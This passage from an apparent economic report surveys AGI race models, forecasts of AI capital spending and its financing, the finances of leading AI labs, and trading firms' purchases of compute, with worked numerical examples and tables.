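*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the same problem among firms. Each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve its chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

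In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while a firm that loses to an equally careless rival can expect −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it itself than have a rival build it. With these payoffs, winning has a negative expected value once competition pushes the risk of catastrophe above one third.

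In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It can also make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### When both sides could slow down

Two rival states may both prefer not to race if each believes the other will hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

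Acceleration is the best choice whatever the other country does if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting c. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, their chances return to 50%, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country has no reason to accelerate while its rival goes slowly. But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will lose the 30 anyway, and joining in still gains 16. It is then stable for both to go slowly or for both to accelerate, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Tan's result corresponds to the case where the rival is already accelerating.

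The countries also earn something from AI before AGI arrives. If p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what each country earns when both go slowly, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone, the slow pace is stable when:

[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, restraint survives only if the slow pace yields at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to yield at least 6 more. With c at 30, restraint survives even if acceleration yields 1.6 more per round at a 10% chance of AGI, or 14 more at 50%. Near-term earnings matter less as AGI gets closer, which makes a race harder to stop when the prize outweighs the danger and easier when the danger is greater.

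For companies, accelerating is probably more profitable in the short run too, since customers switch to better and cheaper systems. When AGI looks distant, the threat that the other would race in response could still keep both sides slow, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification. Their conclusions would also change if the second country to reach AGI could copy the leader and do better, which they consider plausible.

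### Saving for a share of AGI

Ordinary savers might hurry as well. In Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human labour on the day someone invents it, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns that day:

share of AI labour ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ

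When λ is zero, every household gets an equal share of AI labour. When λ is one, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and when λ is two it gets four times as much. Households don't know when AGI will arrive, so they save in advance.

Maresca used two sets of forecasts for the date, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. He assumed that productivity would grow 30% a year afterwards.

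| Interest rate in the first year of the model | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One-year, equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year, shares follow wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 30-year, equal shares | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 30-year, shares follow wealth | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Interest rates rise because a household's share of AI labour depends only on how much capital it owns. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share and wants compensation. The productive return on capital falls because households buy so much of it. All households in the model start out the same and save the same amount, so saving more reduces their consumption without changing their shares.

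Households in the model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. Much of the urgency comes from the model's assumptions that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth on a single day and that the supply of AI labour is fixed. If people could build or buy more AI labour later, they would have less reason to rush. Real long-term interest rates are also far below 12%, which means few people can be saving like this.

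Arrival dates in the model don't depend on investment, so it can't show whether the saving would speed up AGI. But it does suggest that an AI company could raise money cheaply by selling shares even as borrowing became expensive. Savers who wanted a claim on future AI labour would accept a low return on shares in whatever they expected to provide it, while lenders would demand a higher return. Someone who fears losing their job to AI has a similar reason to buy AI shares.

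### Whether being first pays

All these races depend on a large reward for the winner. In trading, a slightly faster firm can take the whole profit from an opportunity. It is less clear that the first company or country to build AGI would keep its lead.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, models a leading and a following bloc of countries and asks when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Normally each gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests. A lead grows if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outpace the copying, but it can also grow without that. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is:

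(learning from use) × (extra use due to better AI) > (catch-up in quality) × (catch-up in use)

Each term is a yearly rate. Suppose the catch-up rates are both 14%, a rate that on its own would halve a lead in quality in about five years. In the long run, the lead shrinks by about 4% a year if the two rates on the left are 10%, and grows by about 6% a year if they are 20%. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on chips faster than the follower can.

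Sytsma's simulations, which cover a wide range of assumptions, produce both lasting leads and convergence. The follower has a much better chance of stopping a lead from growing if it acts early. The model assumes that AI can replace workers completely and is reliable and under control, so it probably makes a lasting lead look easier to achieve than it is. It also measures the income of whole economies, and a country could gain a lasting lead while competition between its AI companies left their investors with very little.

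*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom. It is much less certain that the companies that make models and applications will be profitable. Many customers may settle for "good enough" AI, and open-weight models could make that a commodity that many suppliers sell at similar prices. Chipmakers, by contrast, benefit from the race among these companies because they get paid whoever wins.

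The value of being first to a capability depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to match it. Suppose a lab earns a steady profit from a new capability until a free equivalent appears. At a discount rate of 15%, a six-month lead is worth about 7% as much as earning the same profit forever, and a one-year lead is worth about 13%. A lab can keep earning by producing better systems, but it has to pay to develop each one.

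A lead in AGI could leave followers with almost nothing if the system quickly improved itself or gave its owner military dominance. Tan's model assumes this by setting the follower's share close to zero. Investors who think a rival could copy AGI within a year have much more reason to wait.

### Restraint and its limits

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable systems. In the race models, a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer to race if the others won't, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

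Labs sometimes choose not to release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software, and decided not to release it publicly. This is hard to reconcile with the simple assumption that every lab deploys a model as soon as it can profit. However, withholding a product is different from stopping research. A lab can still use an unreleased model for its own work, so withholding it may reduce the lab's revenue without putting it far behind its competitors.

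A lab loses least by holding back when it is well ahead or expects its rivals to hold back too. If a competitor were about to release a similar model, a lab that waited would lose customers, and the flaws would be exposed anyway. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the rewards for going first. CNAS similarly argues that if the United States paused until it had fully resolved the risks of misuse and loss of control, it could lose ground to rivals that accepted no such limits.

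## Where the money comes from and what limits it

A company that decides not to wait needs money for compute. The largest technology companies paid for most of the early AI boom with their own cash, but by late 2026 several were spending more than their businesses brought in. They now rely more on lenders and new shareholders, and the amount of money available from them can change sharply from month to month.

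### Capital spending and the forecasts

Most of the money goes into capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the whole year. About 60% of that will go on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion.

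Forecasts for 2027 range from about $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion. UBS raised its forecast to the top of that range in November, Asianet Newsable reported. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026) gives JPMorgan's figure and a lower one from Goldman Sachs for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. Two other figures, one from the broker Jefferies, reported by NDTV Profit, and one cited by Ma (2026) in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, cover only four or five companies.

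| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | AI capex, whole industry | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | just over $0.7 trillion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | about level |
| Goldman Sachs | AI capex of hyperscalers | $0.8 trillion (implied) | $1.2 trillion | not given |
| Jefferies | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | not given | over $1.04 trillion | not given |
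| Projections cited by Ma | those four and Oracle | nearly $0.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

The totals differ partly because forecasters count different companies. UBS includes neoclouds, which are specialist firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. It attributes 80% of its $1.4 trillion total to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, and that share, about $1.1 trillion, is closer to the narrower counts. JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 matches UBS's but starts from a lower base, so JPMorgan expects spending to nearly double, while UBS expects it to grow by 40%. AI spending is also hard to measure because company accounts rarely separate it from other capex. If a finance company buys chips and leases them to an AI developer, the developer's own capex may not include them.

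*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), started from chip sales instead. It took Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's revenue, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, and added the cost of the data centres and power the chips would need. This gave total spending of $765 billion for 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

Annual spending depends heavily on how long chips last. Replacing $1 trillion of chips costs $250 billion a year if they last four years, but $167 billion if they last six. New data centres cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt of power, compared with about $10 million for older cloud facilities. Cheaper chips would lower total spending if buyers needed a fixed amount of compute, but might hardly change it if buyers responded by using more.

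Most forecasters expect growth in AI investment to slow sharply in 2028. UBS's figures imply growth of 7%. JPMorgan expects that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, companies will plan roughly flat spending for the following quarter. The Chinese journalist 文 (2026) reports in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* that Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow 12% in 2028, while Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. But UBS was still revising its figure for 2026 in November of that year, so forecasts for 2028 deserve little confidence.

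### Third-quarter results in 2026

Cloud customers were buying much more. Google Cloud's revenue was 103% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, Oracle's cloud revenue was up 62% and Microsoft's Azure was up 48%. All three had grown more slowly in the previous quarter. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) puts Google Cloud's backlog, the signed orders it has yet to fulfil, at $561 billion. Some of this demand comes from AI labs. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to Google, Amazon and other suppliers, so cloud revenue growth is weaker evidence that ordinary businesses will pay for AI than it appears.

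Several of the same companies had negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex). Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative figure in 22 years as a public company, and −$9.1 billion in the third. Meta's was −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Jefferies put Amazon's at −$35 billion. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData in IT-Online, but that was 27% less than a year before.

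These companies still report profits, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, while the company has to pay for it at once. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the same quarter. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the third quarter of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Grace Peters of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks 2027 could be the low point for the hyperscalers as a group, as Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan’s Grace Peters Sees AI Handling 40% Of US Tasks By 2040* (2026) reports.

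AI might also erode the profits that pay for it. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Alphabet blamed a slowdown in search advertising on greater use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine that so far earns less from adverts. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% the day after the results, their worst day on record, while Microsoft's rose.

### Who supplies the money and who bears the loss

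Companies have already earned their operating cash, so they can spend it without a lender's approval. If the investment fails, shareholders bear the loss through lower profits and a lower share price. Managers can cut future budgets within weeks, but they can't easily escape contracts they have signed. Meta alone has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). JPMorgan expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centres from 2027 to 2031, and thinks $2.9 trillion of this will have to be equity, mostly from the companies' own cash flow.

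Bonds supply much of the rest. JPMorgan expects AI-focused companies to sell $368 billion of investment-grade bonds, the safer kind, in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027. It also expects $65 billion of lending to riskier borrowers in 2027, and $25 billion to $35 billion of securities backed by pools of payments. Bondholders who keep their bonds to maturity lose money only if the borrower defaults, which is unlikely at a company like Microsoft even if its data centres earn little. They can't normally demand early repayment, but they can suddenly stop buying new bonds. Construction would slow later, because developers raise money well ahead and much of the building planned for 2027 is already funded.

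Private credit funds, run by firms such as Apollo and Blackstone, lend directly instead of buying bonds on public markets. They often lend to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for a single deal, which buys chips or a building and leases them to an AI company. In October 2026 SpaceX said an Apollo affiliate would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to it, with principal payments of about $40 billion. The lenders lose money if the tenant stops paying and the equipment sells for less than the remaining debt. A tenant is most likely to stop paying when demand for compute has collapsed, which is also when old chips will sell for little. If the lenders release money in stages, a failed deal can also leave a project half finished.

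Chipmakers can finance their own customers by buying their shares or guaranteeing their debts. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom showed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* lists Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and other suppliers among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. If a customer can't pay its debts, the supplier bears the loss, probably at a bad time, because the customer has usually stopped ordering chips too. Suppliers have to honour guarantees they have signed, but can stop offering new ones immediately.

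People who buy new shares have no right to repayment, which suits a company that may wait years for profits. But the price they will pay can change quickly. In early October 2026, prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. If it had needed the money in the first week of November, it might have had to accept a much lower valuation.

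Even the richest companies now sell shares to pay for AI. Alphabet increased its equity offerings to $84.75 billion in 2026, and Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) describes a company filing about a possible need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

### What the labs earn and what they have promised

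OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sign contracts that they can pay for only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Their run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, are unaudited. Anthropic published its run rate in its IPO filing, while OpenAI's comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's commitments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president for the company's compute budget. The figure for OpenAI's commitments is a year old and comes from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025).

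| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate (unaudited) | $81 billion at the end of October 2026 | $50 billion in October 2026 |
| Spending on compute | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Computing commitments | over $70 billion within 12 months, over $450 billion by 2030, another $450 billion by 2045 | $1.4 trillion, as of December 2025 |

Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter, $11.6 billion for the second and $16.8 billion for the third, though the third-quarter figure comes from press reports. Quarterly growth fell from about 150% to 45%. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, which would amount to 48% growth over a full quarter, so growth had stopped slowing but hadn't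 returned to its earlier pace.

Anthropic's half-year accounts show an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge caused mainly by the rise in the company's own valuation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of half-year figures like these.

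According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic's customers are therefore paying for a lot of research. If the company had to save money quickly, it would probably cut research before the service that brings in revenue.

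Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary, partly because the company withheld the total from the prospectus it published in October. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch counted deals worth up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch's figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

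The $450 billion due by 2030 averages a little over $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's October run rate. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the company held $131 billion in June, and it raised about $105 billion for itself in November. Ignoring other costs, that money would cover about two years of average payments with no revenue. A few months without new funding wouldn't stop Anthropic, but several years of flat revenue might. OpenAI looks more exposed, since its 2026 compute budget is as large as a full year's revenue at the October rate.

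### Whether credit will run short

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examined how Anthropic financed the $50 billion building programme it announced in November 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate was then below $9 billion, yet outside lenders supplied nearly the whole amount. A special-purpose vehicle arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Companies building five data centres, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, borrowed another $15.2 billion. The cloud firm Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

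The chip loan has three parts, called tranches. The first, of $6 billion, pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The second, of $24 billion, pays 5.75%. The third, of $4.5 billion, pays 8.5% because its lenders are repaid last. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers what lenders in the first two tranches are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders in the third have no such protection. Google similarly backs the data-centre lenders in case Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize.

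Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Lenders took some risk with only Anthropic to rely on, and they agreed to much of the debt before its revenue surged. But Broadcom backed all but 13% of the chip loan. The companies behind the deal hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At a similar price per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion to cover the same share. Lenders might reasonably doubt that one company could honour a guarantee that large in a bust.

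Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks credit could end the investment boom early. Yields on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have risen since October relative to those on safer bonds, and insurance against a default by Oracle or CoreWeave has become more expensive. JPMorgan's analysts think debt markets are approaching the limit of what they can absorb. According to the bank's outlook for 2027, covered in Mint's *AI's trillion-dollar infrastructure bet* (2026), governments are also borrowing more from the same investors.

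Higher interest rates alone wouldn't do much damage. The yield on a $3.1 billion CoreWeave financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, which adds about $23 million a year in interest. By comparison, if CoreWeave spent the whole $3.1 billion on chips that last five years, the chips would lose about $620 million in value each year. It would be much worse if lenders refused to lend at any reasonable rate, but that hadn't happened to large borrowers. In late October, SpaceX closed its $40 billion deal and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds within a week.

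Weaker companies would run out of credit first. UBS expects some neoclouds to delay projects or merge, but it estimates that neoclouds account for only about 8% of AI capex. If one failed, a stronger company could buy its chips. Epoch AI is therefore probably right about the next year or so, at least for labs with strong backers. Wood's warning is more plausible for 2028, because by then investors may hold as much AI debt as they want.

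### Limits that money can't quickly remove

Alphabet owns more AI compute than any other company, but it still rents extra capacity at higher cost because it can't get enough of its own, S&P Global reports. A new data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, permits, transformers or skilled workers, and local opposition is growing. In an essay using mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the size of a lab's investment.

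| Lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
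| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. The delays accumulate because investors prefer to expand in steps and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. At its growth rate of 2.2x a year, OpenAI's stock of compute would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. The one-year estimate is rough, and one passage of the essay instead gives eight months per tenfold increase as the normal case and four months as plausible. Companies can also sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects normally take one to two years.

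A shortage of transformers could also limit funding by delaying projects. Lee and Greenbaum warn that if enough projects stall at once, investors may start to doubt that revenue will arrive in time and put off their next commitments.

The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted hadn't appeared by mid-2026. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2025 and planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. One likely reason is that labs have been renting capacity that would otherwise have gone to other users, which is quicker than building more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models and systems that recommend videos or adverts, among other things. The five-lab estimate is uncertain because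 outsiders don't know exactly how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other work.

A lab with enough money can outbid other users for computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of that year.

This source of growth could run out within a few years. In Epoch AI's example, the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling it, they would need worldwide AI capex to more than double every year, even as chips improved, but UBS and JPMorgan expect capex to grow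 little or not at all in 2028. If spending stayed flat, the world's stock of compute would still grow for some years.

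## Trading firms as early buyers

Trading firms use AI to predict prices and trade securities with their own money, and they take up some of the computing power that AI labs would like to rent. Al Bayan reports that trading and other financial firms are among the biggest buyers of computing equipment after the technology giants. They might also pay for an early AGI system before other companies would.

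### Why trading could pay first

Most companies that buy an AI system need customers for whatever it produces, but a trading firm doesn't. If a system predicts prices slightly better than the market does, the firm can change its orders the same day, and it can use the same prediction to trade $1 million or $10 million.

The firm also finds out quickly whether the system works. How quickly depends on the strategy's Sharpe ratio, S, which is its average yearly return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility of that return. As a rule of thumb, telling skill from luck takes:

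years of trading ≈ (2 / S)²

A firm that makes thousands of small trades a day might have a Sharpe ratio of 10, so it needs about two weeks of results to distinguish a working strategy from luck. An investor who holds shares for years and has a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Fast feedback is therefore an advantage of frequent trading, not of finance in general. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades this way, went from 2016 to July 2026 without a losing month, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*.

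Trading also suits a system that makes mistakes, as an early AGI system would. A hospital couldn't use a system that was right 51% of the time, but a trading firm could. If the firm has a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal and independent bets, it has only about a 2% chance of losing money overall, before costs.

### What limits the profit

A firm that buys a lot of shares pushes up the price it pays. Researchers have found in many markets that this price impact grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded. If α is the firm's edge (how far it correctly expects the price to move), σ is the share's normal daily movement, V is the value of all trading in the share that day and Q is the amount the firm trades, then its profit is about:

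Q × (α − σ√(Q / V))

The table applies this to a share that normally moves 2% a day and has $1 billion of daily trading.

| Amount the firm trades | Price impact | Profit with a 0.3% edge | Profit with a 0.6% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| $10 million | 0.2% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $22.5 million | 0.3% | nothing | $67,500 |
| $40 million | 0.4% | −$40,000 | $80,000 |

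More capital raises profit only up to a point, which is $10 million for the smaller edge. But doubling the edge raises the highest possible profit eightfold, so a firm that already has plenty of capital should be willing to pay a lot for better predictions. If the firm could repeat these trades in the shares of 1,000 companies on 250 days a year, it would earn $2.5 billion a year with the smaller edge and $20 billion with the larger one. This assumption is generous, because few companies' shares trade so heavily and predictions about different shares often go wrong together.

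Renaissance Technologies ran into this limit with its Medallion fund. The fund returned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. Renaissance nevertheless closed the fund to outsiders and kept paying out profits to stop it from growing much beyond $10 billion.

Edges also fade when other traders find them. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published methods of predicting share returns. The methods earned 26% less outside the period originally studied, and 58% less after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the original results were luck, and much of the further drop probably came from investors copying the methods. Alex Davies, the chief technology officer of Jump Trading, thinks that even a perfect solution would stop working, because using it would change the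 market. In The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*, he contrasts this with translation, because people don't make a language harder in order to confuse translation software.

Trading firms spend some of their money on beating one another by tiny fractions of a second. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moved in one city, the first trader to reach the other could profit from the old price. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that saved three milliseconds on the round trip. The winner of such a race can earn back that much money, while everyone else gets a correct price a few milliseconds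 sooner. Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that a tiny lead in speed would be worth almost nothing.

These races continue. Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* (2025) describes a fight over radio links at the London Stock Exchange's data centre. But the races are a poor source of money for AGI. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later estimated that they cost investors about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and large AI models are far too slow to take part. An early AGI system would be more useful for trades that last from minutes to weeks. More accurate prices have some social value over those periods, although a firm may still spend heavily just to predict a price change slightly before its rivals.

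### What trading firms bought in 2026

In April 2026 Jane Street committed about $6 billion to rent computing power from CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds (CoreWeave, 2026). It later signed a second contract, for about $13 billion over five years, with Crusoe, a data-centre company. NDTV Profit's *Crusoe Signs Roughly $13 Billion AI Cloud Deal With Jane Street* attributes that figure to unnamed sources.

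Jane Street also has its own data centre in Texas with 4,032 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Its researchers bid for time on them in an internal auction, according to *Jane Street's AI Evolution* (Miller, 2026). The firm has held early talks about building another centre of 100 to 200 megawatts, according to *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* (杨). Ron Minsky, who helps lead its technology division, said a shortage of compute was holding back experiments. He expected the firm to grow from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands.

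Hudson River Trading, a rival trading firm, became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026. By August it had signed a much larger multiyear contract, according to *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026). Reuters put the value at several billion dollars, though neither company gave an exact figure.

XTX Markets, a British firm, claims to have over 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024, according to *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray). The ranking draws on firms' websites and job advertisements. Firms want to impress applicants, so these claims deserve some caution. XTX has also been building its own site in Finland, where it planned to invest over €1 billion and eventually open five data centres (XTX Markets, 2025). The first, with a capacity of 22.5 megawatts, opened in November 2026, according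 to *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (ServerNews, 2026). XTX complained that land permits for power lines, which used to take months, now take years.

Trading firms keep buying compute even when prices rise after they have signed. Suppliers such as Dell and Lenovo have asked for 25% to 30% more at delivery than they had agreed months earlier, and sometimes 45% more. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Optiver were among the buyers affected. One of Al Bayan's sources said that buyers accept the increases because computing capacity has become strategically valuable. This is good evidence that the firms expect compute to be profitable, but each may also fear falling behind the others.

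### How large the sector is

Jane Street took in a record $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, and its $6 billion CoreWeave commitment equals about 15% of that. But the firm will pay over several years. If the CoreWeave contract also lasts five years, the two cloud contracts together will cost $3.8 billion a year, or about 10% of 2025 revenue. The firm can easily afford that while trading goes well. It made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

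In July Jane Street lost $15 billion, about four years' worth of those cloud payments. Part of the loss came from its exposure to Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund whose portfolio fell 67% that month. Jane Street's trading revenue for the year was still above $40 billion at the end of July, and the Crusoe contract was reported about a month later. The loss evidently didn't stop the firm from buying compute, but a longer fall in AI shares could reduce its income and the value of its AI investments at the same time.

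A rough estimate for the whole sector requires several guesses. The cost of the planned data centre in this table is based on the earlier figures of $15 million to $20 million per megawatt for construction and about $35 million per megawatt for chips.

| Buyer | Assumption | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street's cloud contracts | $19 billion over five years | $3.8 billion |
| Jane Street's planned data centre | 100 to 200 megawatts, with the cost spread over five years | $1.0 billion to $2.2 billion |
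| Hudson River Trading | $3 billion to $10 billion over five years | $0.6 billion to $2.0 billion |
| XTX | 25,000 GPUs at $40,000 each over five years, plus buildings | $0.4 billion |
| All other trading firms | half to all of Jane Street's cloud bill | $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion |
| Total | | about $8 billion to $12 billion |

The trading sector's total is 1.0% to 1.5% of the nearly $800 billion that the largest technology companies will spend on capex in 2026. Even if the true total is twice the estimate, the share is only about 3%. Five technology companies have promised to spend over $3 trillion in the future, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, and Jane Street's $19 billion in commitments is about 0.6% of that.

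The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* says the firm has contracted more AI compute than most model developers ever will. That may be true, since many developers are small, but OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about 13 times Jane Street's yearly cloud bill.

### Whether language models can trade profitably

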